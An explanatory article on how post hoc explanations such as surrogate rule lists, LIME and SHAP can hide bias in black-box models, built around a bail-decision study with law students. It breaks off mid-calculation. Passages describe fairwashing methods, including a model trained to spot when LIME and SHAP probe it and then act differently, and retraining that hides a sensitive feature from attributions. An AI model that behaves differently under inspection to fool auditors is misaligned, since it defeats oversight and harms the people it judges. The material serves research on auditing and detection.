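# Misleading explanations that win unwarranted trust in AI models

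## What makes an explanation misleading, and trust in a model unwarranted?

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home on bail or waits in jail for trial. A statistical model can help by classing each defendant as risky or not risky. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, built such a model for an experiment. One of its rules applies only to African American defendants and classes the men who do not pay rent as risky. They also produced an explanation of the model, a short list of if-then rules about factors such as the current charge, earlier arrests and missed court dates. The list agrees with the model on almost every defendant but does not mention race or gender.

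A judge who read only the explanation could not learn that the model treats defendants differently by race. A *misleading explanation* is one that leads people to judge a model differently than they do when they see the model itself, and the confidence that the bail explanation could create is an example of *unwarranted trust*. An explanation can mislead even if every detail is true, and it can also turn people against a good model.

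### Black-box models and post hoc explanations

A *black-box model* is a model whose internal workings the reviewer cannot see or follow. A reviewer is anyone who uses an explanation to judge a model or its outputs, such as a doctor, a bank's auditor or a regulator. Usually the reviewer cannot follow the model because it is too complex. Deep neural networks and random forests (which pool the predictions of many decision trees) are accurate because they capture intricate patterns in large datasets, and Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that even the practitioners who deploy these models and the regulators who oversee them often find the computations too complex to follow. A model can also be a black box because a company keeps it secret. The bail model is a readable list of rules, and it was a black box only because Lakkaraju and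 Bastani did not show it to the participants who were judging an explanation.

A *post hoc explanation* is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after the model is built. Some AI systems had explanation components as early as the 1970s, including the medical program MYCIN, but explanations of today's models often come from a second algorithm. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) find it ironic that the remedy for one complicated system is another.

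Some post hoc explanations describe a whole model. A *surrogate model*, like the bail explanation, is a simple, readable model, such as a small decision tree or a list of rules, fitted to imitate the black-box model's outputs. Other explanations cover a single output. A *feature attribution* scores each input feature for its contribution to that output. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many altered copies of one input, records the black-box model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), scores a feature by how much the expected prediction changes once that feature's value is known, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. Lundberg and Lee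 also observe that any explanation of a prediction is itself a model, a simpler approximation of the original, so a reviewer using any of these methods is looking at a substitute for the black-box model.

The case for showing reviewers this substitute is that a model can have serious faults despite high accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that would be useless elsewhere. A reviewer who saw only the 94% figure would probably have approved it.

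Reviewers use explanations to decide whether to act on one prediction and whether to deploy the model at all, two decisions that Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish. Lakkaraju and Bastani study deployment, after which individual decisions may go unchecked. The people who supply explanations can also have different aims. Martens and colleagues list five purposes, including getting people to accept a system and exposing its erroneous reasoning. A company that wants its model adopted has no reason to prefer the same explanation as an auditor who wants to find the model's faults.

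### Fidelity

Methods that build surrogates mostly aim for *fidelity*, the share of cases in which the explanation's predictions agree with the model's. Write B for the black-box model, E for the explanation, and B(x) and E(x) for their outputs on a case x. The expected disagreement between them over the data is

$$L(E,B) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\,\mathbb{I}[E(x) \neq B(x)]\,\big]$$

where p is the distribution of cases and the indicator 𝕀 equals 1 when the outputs differ and 0 when they match. Fidelity is 1 − L(E,B). If a rule list and a bail model disagree about 20 defendants in 1,000, then L is 0.02 and fidelity is 98%.

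Feature attributions must meet a local version of the same requirement. LIME's simple model should approximate the black-box model for inputs close to the one being explained, but it may be quite wrong for inputs further away. The sum of SHAP's scores and a baseline value must equal the model's output for that input, a condition Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

Fidelity is an average, so it can hide where the disagreements fall. If the 20 defendants in the example all belonged to a group of 50, the explanation would be wrong about 40% of that group and still score 98%. A more basic limitation is that the formula includes only outputs, not the features used to reach them. Two models can give the same answers from different inputs when a permitted feature is correlated closely enough with a forbidden one to stand in for it, as a postcode sometimes can for race. Such a feature is called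 a *proxy feature*, and the bail explanation relies on correlations of this kind.

### A definition based on people's verdicts

Fidelity cannot settle whether an explanation misleads, so Lakkaraju and Bastani compare readers' trust in the model with whether the model is trustworthy. They let O(E) equal 1 if a person who sees explanation E trusts the model B, and 0 if not. Likewise, O\*(B) equals 1 if B is trustworthy, and 0 if not. The explanation is misleading when O(E) ≠ O\*(B).

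O\* is difficult to measure because it stands for the "correct" verdict on the model, which nobody can observe directly. Lakkaraju and Bastani estimate it by showing some participants the model itself and others an explanation, then asking everyone whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it. This is why they needed a model that people could read. In practice, then, an explanation is misleading when people who see it reach a different verdict from people who see the model.

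They expected these verdicts to depend mostly on which features people find. A *prohibited feature* is an input the reviewer believes the model must not use, and a *desired feature* is one the reviewer expects a sound model to use. They asked their participants, all law students, to sort the features in the bail data into these categories. Race and gender were the top prohibited features, and earlier jail terms and past failures to appear in court were the top desired ones.

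Under this definition, an explanation is also misleading if people who see it reject a model that people who see the model itself would approve. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit officer who receives SHAP scores for 20 features, cannot make sense of them, and ignores a model that would have substantially improved the bank's lending. Discussions of misleading explanations tend to focus on bad models that look good, but rejecting a good model can also do a lot of harm.

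The standard is also a human judgement, which sets it apart from the work that introduced the term *fairwashing*. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, defined it as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical values. They imagine a company that fears an audit, generates many rule lists that closely imitate its unfair model, and shows the auditor one that looks fairer. They call the search for such a list *rationalization*. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, defined it more narrowly as manipulating post hoc explanations so that a fairer model can serve as the explanation of an unfair one.

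The 2019 work counts a surrogate as fairwashing, without using human reviewers, if it has high fidelity and a clearly smaller demographic parity gap than the model it explains. This gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. If a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, the gap is 0.2, and a high-fidelity surrogate with a gap of 0.05 would probably count as fairwashing.

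The two standards can give different results. Popoola and Sheppard describe two loan applicants who differ only in the group they belong to. Both get the loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other. If the whole population looked like this pair, the parity gap would be zero. No surrogate could have a smaller gap, so no explanation could count as fairwashing by the 2019 test. People who read the model's rules might well still reject it, and an explanation that hid the double standard would then be misleading by Lakkaraju and Bastani's definition.

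Judging explanations by people's reactions seems right when the question is whether people get fooled, but it has drawbacks. Groups of reviewers could disagree about which features are acceptable, so the same explanation could be misleading for one group and harmless for another. If the people who see the model wrongly approve it, an explanation that wins the same approval is not counted as misleading. The definition treats trust as yes or no, whereas a study produces percentages, and it does not specify how large a difference must be to count. The comparison also needs a model that reviewers can read, so it can't be applied directly to most of the models that need explaining.

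### Inaccurate, selective, accidental and deliberate

People often confuse whether an explanation is accurate with whether someone meant it to deceive. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit model whose explanation lists "employment stability" as a factor when the model does not use it. Such an explanation is wrong, or in their term "unfaithful". The bail explanation is also unfaithful, because it includes missed court dates, which the model does not use. It reproduces the model's outputs almost perfectly but misstates the reasons for them, so it is accurate only about the outputs.

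A selective explanation contains no false statement. In another of Martens and colleagues' examples, a bank tells a rejected loan applicant that the model would have approved her if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked for a smaller loan. The bank doesn't tell her that the model would also have approved her if she had been a man. Both explanations are correct, but only the second would have led her to complain.

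Even an explanation that is true and leaves out nothing important can lead people to a worse choice. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) gave 50 people a map with several routes and travel times, let them choose, and then had software agents recommend a route that was typically longer. One agent gave long, truthful descriptions of topography and traffic signals that added no useful information. It was one of the two most persuasive agents, which got people to switch over 43% of the time. An agent that recommended a wrong route without any explicit explanation got people to switch 10.7% of the time. That agent also showed the routes in a table ranked by speed, so the missing explanation probably accounts for only part of the difference.

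In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) call an explanation that misleads by accident an "explainability pitfall", in contrast to dark patterns, which designers craft to trick users. In their case study, participants watched videos of three robots that behaved identically and differed only in how they "thought out loud". One displayed only unlabelled numbers, which were its Q-values, or estimates of how useful each available action would be. Participants with a background in AI found this robot the least understandable but still rated it more intelligent. Participants without that background took the incomprehensible numbers as a sign of intelligence. The researchers had shown the numbers in good faith and had not expected these reactions.

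Fairwashing is deliberately misleading, but it does not require a false explanation. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) give an example in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*. A bank that favours one demographic group can tell a rejected applicant that twice the income would have secured the loan, and withhold the explanation that mentions the group. The bank can do this because several explanations of the same decision can be valid, and it chooses which one to give.

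A reviewer usually cannot tell from the explanation whether anyone intended to mislead. Someone acting in good faith could use a method that favours short rule lists, and it could drop race because other features carry nearly the same information. The result might look just like a list designed to hide it. Popoola and Sheppard accordingly treat fairwashing as a structural risk of all post hoc explanations, and criticise earlier surveys for treating it as an unusual attack. Their argument establishes that honest explanations can mislead, but not how often they do.

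### Trust, reliance and warrant

*Trust* is a reviewer's stated willingness to depend on a model or deploy it, while *reliance* is how often people actually follow the model's outputs. The distinction goes back to Lee and See's 2004 work on automation, which treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the confusion caused by ignoring it, using two experiments that both set out to measure trust. Lai and Tan found that explanations increased trust, which they measured as the percentage of cases in which people followed the machine's prediction. Cheng and colleagues found that the explanation interface made no difference to trust, which they measured with a survey scale. The results do not conflict, because Lai and Tan measured reliance and Cheng and colleagues measured trust.

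People can also trust one system more than another without relying on it more. Scharowski and colleagues cite work by Dzindolet and others in which participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others, yet were equally likely to rely on all of them. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on explanations, reports that what people said differed from what they did in several studies. Lakkaraju and Bastani's deployment question measures trust, but none of their participants had to decide a bail case with the model's help, so their results cannot show how anyone would use the model in court.

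*Over-reliance* is following the model when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting its output when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) stresses that a high rate of agreement with a model does not show whether people rely on it appropriately. Someone who accepts every output of a system that is right 95% of the time will do well overall but over-rely in the other 5% of cases. The review also suggests that careful evidence is thin. Of 729 search results, it kept 22 peer-reviewed studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and 20 of those used novices.

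*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "contract" for what a person trusts a model to do. A reviewer might trust the bail model to predict accurately and to ignore race, and be right only about the first. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can do what the contract specifies. Trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and *unwarranted* otherwise. If a polished interface raises confidence without reflecting the model's ability, the resulting trust is unwarranted, even if the model is good.

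On this account, an explanation can do its job by lowering trust. Jacovi and colleagues include warranted distrust among the aims of explanation, so an explanation succeeds if it leads a reviewer to reject the bail model after finding that it uses race. They also propose to test whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, changing how trustworthy the model really is, and measuring trust again. Suppose the court replaced the biased bail model with one that worked exactly by the rules in the explanation. Reviewers who had seen only the explanation would see the same rules as before and have no reason to trust the model more or less, so their trust does not depend on whether the model uses race.

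## How can an explanation match a biased model almost perfectly and still hide the bias?

Lakkaraju and Bastani found that a bail model and the rules in its explanation agreed on 98.2% of the defendants whose records had been set aside for testing, although only the model uses race and gender. This can happen when permitted features predict a prohibited one and so act as proxies for it. Rules that never mention the prohibited feature can then reproduce the outputs of a model that depends on it.

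### A proxy feature at work

Suppose a court has records of 1,000 defendants, 500 of whom belong to group A. Its black-box model labels everyone in group A risky and everyone else not risky. Of the 500 people in group A, 490 live in neighbourhood N, and 490 of the 500 other defendants live elsewhere. Someone explains the model with a one-line surrogate: "risky if the defendant lives in N".

| Defendants | Number | Model's label | Surrogate's label |
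|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, living in N | 490 | Risky | Risky |
| Group A, living elsewhere | 10 | Risky | Not risky |
| Other group, living in N | 10 | Not risky | Risky |
| Other group, living elsewhere | 490 | Not risky | Not risky |

The two rules disagree about 20 people, so the surrogate has 98% fidelity. A reviewer who saw only the surrogate and its fidelity score would conclude that the model classifies people by address.

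If any of the 1,000 defendants changed group but kept the same address, the model's label would flip and the surrogate's would not. So a reviewer who uses the surrogate to check whether a defendant would have been labeled differently in the other group gets the wrong answer every time. Fidelity doesn't measure this, because it compares labels only on the existing records, where group and address nearly always go together.

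The 20 exceptions are the only records that distinguish the two rules, and the surrogate is wrong about all of them. Ten are members of group A who live outside N. The model labels them risky, but the explanation implies that they aren't. Because the exceptions are only 20 of 1,000 people, the surrogate's overall error rate is 2%, which looks like ordinary imprecision.

The surrogate hides the cause of the bias much better than the effect. It labels 98% of group A risky and 2% of the other group, a parity gap of 0.96 compared with the model's gap of 1. The rule names no group, but anyone who ran it on the court's records and split the results by group would see the disparity. Any surrogate's rate of risky labels for a group can differ from the model's by no more than the share of that group on which they disagree. With two groups of equal size, the gap can therefore shrink by at most twice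 the overall disagreement, which is 0.04 at 98% fidelity. The gap can shrink more when one group is small. If all 20 errors fell on a group of 50, as in the earlier example, it could shrink by 0.4.

The match also depends on how well the permitted features predict the prohibited one. If address matched group for only 350 of the 500 people on each side, the same surrogate would have 70% fidelity, and a careful reviewer would probably reject it. Few real features track race as closely as N tracks group A, but a surrogate can combine several weaker ones. The bail explanation, for example, uses home ownership, marriage, children, education and rent alongside criminal history.

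An explanation can also get a high fidelity score without using a proxy. If a model labels only 5% of defendants risky, an explanation that predicts "not risky" for everyone has 95% fidelity but doesn't show why the model labels anyone risky. A fidelity score is hard to interpret unless it is compared with the score of a trivial explanation like this one.

### Perfect fidelity from a different feature

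In the court example, the surrogate's predictions still differ from the model's for 20 people. Lakkaraju and Bastani's Theorem 3.1 shows that an explanation can be *potentially misleading* even with perfect fidelity, where no predictions differ.

The theorem is about "potentially" misleading explanations because it uses a simplified reviewer in place of real people. An *acceptable* explanation includes the desired features and omits the prohibited ones. The simplified reviewer trusts a model if the explanation is acceptable and its predictions differ from the model's in at most a set share of cases, written $\epsilon_+$. If the reviewer can read the model directly, it trusts the model when the model itself includes the desired features and omits the prohibited ones. An explanation is potentially misleading when these two verdicts differ. Experiments, including the one with law students, test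 whether real people behave this way.

The proof needs only two features, a desired one, x₁, and a prohibited one, x₂. Draw x₁ from a standard normal distribution (the familiar bell curve centred on 0) and set x₂ equal to x₁. The black-box model uses only the prohibited feature and the explanation uses only the desired one:

$$B(x_1,x_2)=\mathbb{I}[x_2\ge 0],\qquad E(x_1,x_2)=\mathbb{I}[x_1\ge 0]$$

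Because x₁ = x₂ in every case that can occur, the two outputs are always the same:

$$L(E,B)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{I}[E(x_1,x_2)\ne B(x_1,x_2)]\,\big]=0$$

The stand-in reviewer rejects the model when judging it directly, because it relies on a prohibited feature, but trusts it after seeing the explanation, which is acceptable and makes no errors. This difference in verdicts proves the theorem.

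The model and its explanation use no features in common. They would give different outputs on an input such as x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, but no such input ever occurs, so a reviewer could not tell them apart by collecting more data from the same population. Lakkaraju and Bastani define the true outcome as 1 exactly when x₂ ≥ 0, so the biased model never makes a mistake, and checking its accuracy would not help either.

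This is an existence proof for one constructed case, and real features rarely match perfectly.

### How close an acceptable explanation can get

Theorem 3.2 deals with imperfect correlation. It gives conditions under which a model B that reviewers should not trust has an acceptable explanation that matches it well enough to win their trust.

Permitted features might reconstruct race only through a formula too complicated for a readable list of rules. To handle this possibility, Lakkaraju and Bastani introduce an intermediate model, B₊, the best acceptable model, which can be as complicated as necessary but must not use prohibited features.

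The first is L(E,B), the error of the best readable explanation E when it can use any feature. This error is small if B is simple enough for a readable explanation to imitate.

The *restriction error*, $\epsilon_R = L(B_+,B)$, is how often B₊ disagrees with B. It is small when the permitted features contain nearly all the information that B takes from the prohibited ones.

The *acceptable relative error*, $\epsilon_A$, is the fidelity lost by insisting on an acceptable explanation of B₊. Let E′ be the best readable explanation of B₊ using any features, and E₊ the best acceptable one. Then

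$$\epsilon_A = L(E_+,B_+) - L(E',B_+) \ge 0$$

This should be close to zero, because B₊ does not use prohibited features and an explanation of it has little need for them.

The theorem states that E₊ is potentially misleading if

$$L(E,B) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A \le \epsilon_+$$

The proof rests on the triangle inequality. If two classifiers give different labels to a case, any third classifier must disagree with at least one of them. So the error between two classifiers is never more than the sum of their errors against a third. This gives:

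$$\begin{aligned}
L(E_+,B) &\le L(E_+,B_+) + \epsilon_R \\
&= L(E',B_+) + \epsilon_A + \epsilon_R \\
&\le L(E,B_+) + \epsilon_A + \epsilon_R \\
&\le L(E,B) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A
\end{aligned}$$

The first and last lines apply the triangle inequality, with B₊ and then B as the third classifier. The second line is the definition of $\epsilon_A$. The third line holds because E′ is the best explanation of B₊, so E cannot have a smaller error against B₊. If the final sum is within the reviewer's tolerance, the error of E₊ is too, and the stand-in reviewer trusts an untrustworthy model.

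The theorem is correct, but the paper's derivation differs from this one because it contains slips. Both the preprint and the published version reverse the two terms of $\epsilon_A$, which would make it zero or negative. Lakkaraju and Bastani also write that E′ maximises the error against B₊, when it must minimise it, and their chain of inequalities bounds the error of E instead of E₊.

In the court example, suppose reviewers prohibit group and require no other feature. The best unrestricted explanation is "risky if in group A", which has no error, so L(E,B) = 0. The best acceptable model is "risky if in N", so $\epsilon_R$ = 0.02. That model is a readable rule that can serve as its own explanation, so $\epsilon_A$ = 0. The bound is 0.04, while the surrogate's actual error is 0.02. The theorem therefore guarantees that a misleading explanation exists that would satisfy a reviewer who accepts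 95% fidelity. It gives no such guarantee for a reviewer who demands 97%, yet the surrogate would still pass with 98%. The bound is loose because the proof counts the restriction error twice, while the surrogate, which is B₊ itself, incurs it only once.

The bail data fit the same pattern. An explanation that was free to include race and gender reached 98.9% fidelity, and leaving them out lowered this by 0.7 percentage points, to 98.2%. Lakkaraju and Bastani had fitted the bail model to the recorded outcomes, and it was right about 83.28% of the test defendants. However, the model was easy to imitate because they built it with the same rule-learning method they used for the explanations, and a short rule list can imitate another short rule list well. It might do much worse with a large neural network, in which case L(E,B) would be bigger and the theorem's condition harder to meet.

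### Taking race out of the candidate rules

In the court example, a method that selects explanations only for fidelity would choose the honest rule, "risky if in group A", which scores 100%, over the proxy rule, "risky if in N", which scores 98%. It would choose the misleading proxy rule only if somebody made the honest one unavailable.

Lakkaraju and Bastani did this by adapting MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), a method Lakkaraju had helped develop for summarising black-box models. MUSE produces two levels of if-then rules. An outer condition picks out a set of cases, such as defendants currently charged with a felony, and inner rules describe how the model classifies them. The method first collects conditions that occur often in the data, then searches for the combination with the best weighted score on fidelity and several measures of readability, such as using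 few conditions, avoiding overlapping rules, and covering most cases. The user also limits the number and length of the rules.

Two changes make this method generate misleading explanations. The first removes every candidate condition that mentions a prohibited feature from both the outer and inner levels. The second adds a term to the score that counts how many desired features appear somewhere in the rules, whether or not the black-box model uses them.

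The added term rewards an explanation for mentioning a feature, whether or not the feature affects any prediction. For example, one rule in the published bail explanation covers people charged with a misdemeanour who have at most one earlier arrest. It classes those aged 50 or over who have children and no missed court dates as not risky. But "not risky" is already the default, and the only other rule for these people applies to those without children, so deleting the first rule would not change any output. That rule still makes past court attendance appear to count, and the law students had said a sound model should consider attendance.

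Misleading explanations of this kind are also no harder to compute than honest ones. Finding the best set of rules exactly is impractical in both cases, but Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the altered score keeps the mathematical properties that the original approximate search relies on. The search uses the model's outputs and needs no access to its internals. A developer could even make the first change with good intentions, for instance by deleting race from a dataset to protect privacy before fitting a surrogate to it.

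### Other ways to hide a bias

At about the same time, several researchers used small tabular datasets to demonstrate other ways to hide bias. The methods differ in who has to cooperate for the deception to work and in whether they alter the explanation or the model.

In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues tried to shrink the outcome gap itself, which remains visible when an explanation uses a proxy rule. Their algorithm, LaundryML, takes the model's decisions about a group of people who have complained and searches for short rule lists that balance agreement with those decisions against a small parity gap. It produces 50 candidates for each setting of the weights. On US census data, where the task was to predict who earns over $50,000, the model's gap between men and women was 0.13. The chosen rule list had a gap of 0.058 and agreed with 90.8% of the model's decisions. An auditing tool that had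 ranked gender as the model's second most important feature ranked it last for the list. On Florida data about reoffending, the gap fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but agreement was only 74.8%, which is too low to call a close match. A misleading explanation is much easier to find for a single decision, because the rule list has to agree with the model about only one person. For each of 2,634 women the income model had rejected, the algorithm found a list that also rejected her and had no gap among the people most similar to her.

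A company that supplies its own surrogate can choose what reviewers see, so a regulator might prefer to run LIME or SHAP on the model directly. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows how to defeat that check too, with a model that behaves differently when it is being probed. Both methods test a model on altered copies of a real case, which often look unlike any real person, so Slack and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell real cases from altered ones. Their deceptive model applies a biased rule to real cases, such as "high risk if African American". It applies a harmless rule to altered ones, based on a feature unrelated to race. Every real defendant gets the biased decision, while LIME and SHAP mostly measure the harmless rule. The paper's introduction reports that, in tests on data about reoffending, neighbourhood crime and credit, neither method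 flagged race or gender as important for any test case, even though each biased rule relied on one of these features alone.

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, retrained the model instead of adding a detector to it. They took a trained neural network and continued training with an extra penalty. If L is the network's usual training loss, n the number of training cases and j the sensitive feature, the new loss is

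$$L' = L + \frac{\alpha}{n}\,\big\|\nabla_{X_{:,j}} L\big\|$$

The added term measures how much the loss changes when the sensitive feature changes slightly, and α sets how heavily that counts. Training then pushes the network towards a state where small changes to a feature such as gender make little difference near the training cases. On the census data, SHAP ranked gender among the five most important features for about 3,800 people before retraining and for almost none afterwards. For LIME, the number fell from about 4,000 to 29. Four other attribution methods showed the same drop, although the penalty did not target any of the six methods specifically. The effect also carried over to people outside the training data.

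Dimanov and colleagues also used six fairness metrics to compare the models before and after retraining, and found no consistent change. Some models became fairer and others less fair, while gender or race almost disappeared from the explanations. The retrained network may still use the sensitive feature in a way that small changes do not reveal. Or it may have shifted to proxies, in which case a low score for gender is accurate but does not show that the outcomes are unequal. In the court example, a model that really did label people by neighbourhood would correctly get a zero score for group, and it would still label 98% of group A risky.

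The bank in the earlier example hid a bias without changing its model or telling the applicant anything false. It had several valid *counterfactual explanations*, which state what change to someone's details would have produced a different result, and it chose one that didn't mention her gender. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider commits to a procedure, including a rule for ranking the candidate explanations. An explanation is cherry-picked if it isn't the one that ranks first.

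They then show how a provider can get round the definition by choosing the ranking rule after seeing the possible explanations. In their example, a loan model rejects a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and earns €25,000. In one valid counterfactual she earns €28,000 and is a man, which changes two features. In another she earns €26,000, has a permanent job and is 31, which changes three. Under the rule "fewest changes" the first ranks higher, and it exposes the model's use of gender. But the bank can look at the list before announcing that it ranks by overall distance, with each feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The distances are then 1.044 and 1.025, so the counterfactual that leaves gender unchanged ranks first. Ranking by distance is a standard and reasonable choice, so the announced procedure doesn't look odd. Both explanations also have perfect fidelity in the only sense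 that applies to a single case, because the model would approve the altered applicant.

### Results since 2020

Later methods can expose some of these deceptions, but the proxy problem is harder to solve. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, report that their method, AXE, detects with a 100% success rate the kind of attack Slack and colleagues devised. AXE checks how well the features that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output among similar real cases, so it doesn't use the artificial inputs on which the attack depends. If a model decides by race but its explanation names an unrelated feature, AXE detects the deception because that feature doesn't predict the model's output.

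Unlike an irrelevant feature, a proxy does predict the model's output. In the court example, an explanation that named only neighbourhood would let AXE recover the model's label for 98% of defendants, compared with 100% for one that named group. In the setting of Theorem 3.1, the right and wrong explanations would get identical scores. The success rate therefore applies to attacks that substitute an irrelevant feature, not to explanations that substitute a correlated one.

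Popoola and Sheppard go further, concluding that post hoc methods are structurally incapable of certifying that a model's reasoning is fair. They argue that whether a model reasons the same way about different groups depends on what would happen if someone's group changed, and that recorded data cannot show this without assumptions about cause and effect. The two-variable proof fully supports them when a reviewer has only recorded inputs and outputs. A reviewer who can submit new inputs could expose the bias in the court's model immediately by changing the group and keeping the address. But Slack and colleagues designed their model to give false reassurance in exactly that situation. The test is therefore only as reliable as the reviewer's grounds for believing that the model treats invented defendants the same way as real ones.

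## Did legal experts trust a biased bail model when its explanation left out race and gender?

Most did in a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, which asked law students whether they would deploy the model. Some students saw the model's own rules, and others saw a list of rules that matched its outputs but left out race and gender. Of those who saw the model's own rules, 9.1% said they would deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw the list without race and gender. Each group had only about ten people, so neither figure is precise, but the gap is too wide to plausibly be due to chance in how students were assigned to groups.

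### The students and the model

The data describe about 32,000 defendants whom courts in several US states released on bail between 1990 and 2009. Each record has 37 features, covering demographic details, family and housing, the current charge and past criminal records. A defendant counts as risky if he or she fled or committed a new crime after release. Lakkaraju and Bastani used 70% of the records to build the model, 5% to tune its settings and the remaining 25%, about 8,000 people, to test it.

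All 47 participants were law students. Sixteen said they had in-depth knowledge of how bail decisions work, and the other 31 claimed at least some familiarity. The paper calls them "domain experts", which overstates their expertise, since students do not set bail. Still, they knew more about the subject than the online volunteers in most experiments on explanations.

In the first phase, each student marked which of the 37 features a model should use to predict risk and which it should leave out. In both lists, the top two features got far more votes than any others. Lakkaraju and Bastani therefore treated race and gender as the prohibited features, and earlier jail terms and past failures to appear in court as the desired ones.

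They then built a model that the students ought to dislike, because it uses both prohibited features and neither of the desired ones. Its rules first split defendants by race. For people who are not African American, the rules use only criminal history. They classify someone with a prior felony and an active criminal status as risky, and someone with no prior convictions as not risky.

None of the model's rules for African American defendants mentions criminal history. The model classes as risky the men who don't pay rent and anyone who neither lives with a partner nor went to college. Being at least 35 with children counts in a defendant's favour, as does earning $70,000 or more. A law student with no training in statistics could object that the model might class a young Black defendant with no criminal record as risky for living without a partner and not having gone to college.

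### One model presented in four ways

Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment, and the other six tried interactive explanations in a separate follow-up. A random draw decided whether each of the 41 saw the model's own rules or one of three explanations. The rule-selection method described in the previous section produced all three, with different features allowed each time:

- E1 uses neither the prohibited pair nor the desired pair.
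- E2 uses both pairs.
- E3 uses the desired pair and leaves out the prohibited pair. This is the bail explanation from the earlier sections.

The model itself uses the prohibited pair, race and gender, but not the desired pair, so the four displays cover every combination of including or omitting each pair. This lets a reader compare the effect of removing race and gender with the effect of adding the features students want to see.

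Lakkaraju and Bastani also had to keep fidelity nearly constant, because it might affect trust by itself. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) describes an experiment with 327 people in which low-fidelity explanations reduced trust in a moderately accurate system, but high-fidelity ones did not. Both kinds reduced trust in a highly accurate system. If E3 had matched the bail model much better than E2 did, nobody could tell whether students were responding to the match or to the missing features.

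The fidelities were 97.3% for E1, 98.9% for E2 and 98.2% for E3. On a test set of about 8,000 defendants, the explanations therefore disagreed with the model about roughly 220, 90 and 140 people respectively. These differences are small, and they can't account for the results, because E2 had the highest fidelity but won the least trust.

Every participant then answered yes or no to a question that ended "would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?" They also wrote down their reasons. They could take as long as they liked.

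### What the students decided

| What students saw | Race and gender | Earlier jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| E2 | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| E1 | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| E3 | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

The comparison between E2 and E3 is the most informative. Both explanations were fitted to the same model with the same method, their fidelities differ by 0.7 percentage points, and both contain the features that the students wanted. The planned difference is that E2 also contains race and gender. Only 10% of the students who saw E2 would deploy the model, about the same share as among those who saw the model's own rules.

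E2 also listed earlier jail terms and missed court dates, but the students did not trust it. The high trust in E3 is therefore unlikely to be just a response to getting an explanation, or to seeing those two factors on the list.

E2 also shows that an inaccurate explanation need not be misleading. It includes earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which the model doesn't use. But the students who read E2 reached the same verdict as those who read the model itself, so, unlike E1 and E3, it isn't misleading under Lakkaraju and Bastani's definition.

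The result for E1 doesn't fit Lakkaraju and Bastani's theory. The simplified reviewer in their theorems would reject E1 because it lacks earlier jail terms and missed court dates, yet 70% of the students who saw it approved the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani say their experiment supports the simplified reviewer as a good estimate of real people. The results for the other three displays do support this, but the students who saw E1 were easier to satisfy than the theory assumes. Leaving out race and gender seems to have been enough for most of them, even though the explanation lacked the features they had said a sound model should use.

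Lakkaraju and Bastani report that the students' written reasons also suggest their trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. They don't quote any of the answers or say how many students gave this reason.

### How much can about 40 answers show?

Neither the preprint nor the conference version gives the number of students in each group, but the percentages nearly determine it. They fit 1 of 11 students for the model's own rules, 1 of 10 for E2, 7 of 10 for E1 and 8 of 9 for E3. Eight of nine is 88.9%, which would normally round to 89% rather than the reported 88%, but it reproduces the paper's headline claim that E3 made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the model (88.9 divided by 9.09 is 9.8). Seven of eight would round to 88%, but the ratio would be 9.6.

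These inferred groups total 40 people, but 41 took part. Dividing 41 people into four groups cannot give all four percentages, so either one answer is missing from the results or one of the figures is slightly wrong. The calculations that follow depend on the inferred sizes.

With groups this small, it makes sense to use an exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly. Consider the 20 students who saw either the model's own rules or E3. Nine of them said yes. Suppose that what they saw made no difference, so that the same nine would have said yes anyway, and only the random draw determined how many of the nine saw E3. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine people out of 20. In 99 of these, exactly eight of the nine are in the E3 group, and in one of them all nine are. An equally unlikely result in the opposite direction, with all nine in the other group, can happen in 55 ways. The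 probability of a result at least this extreme is therefore

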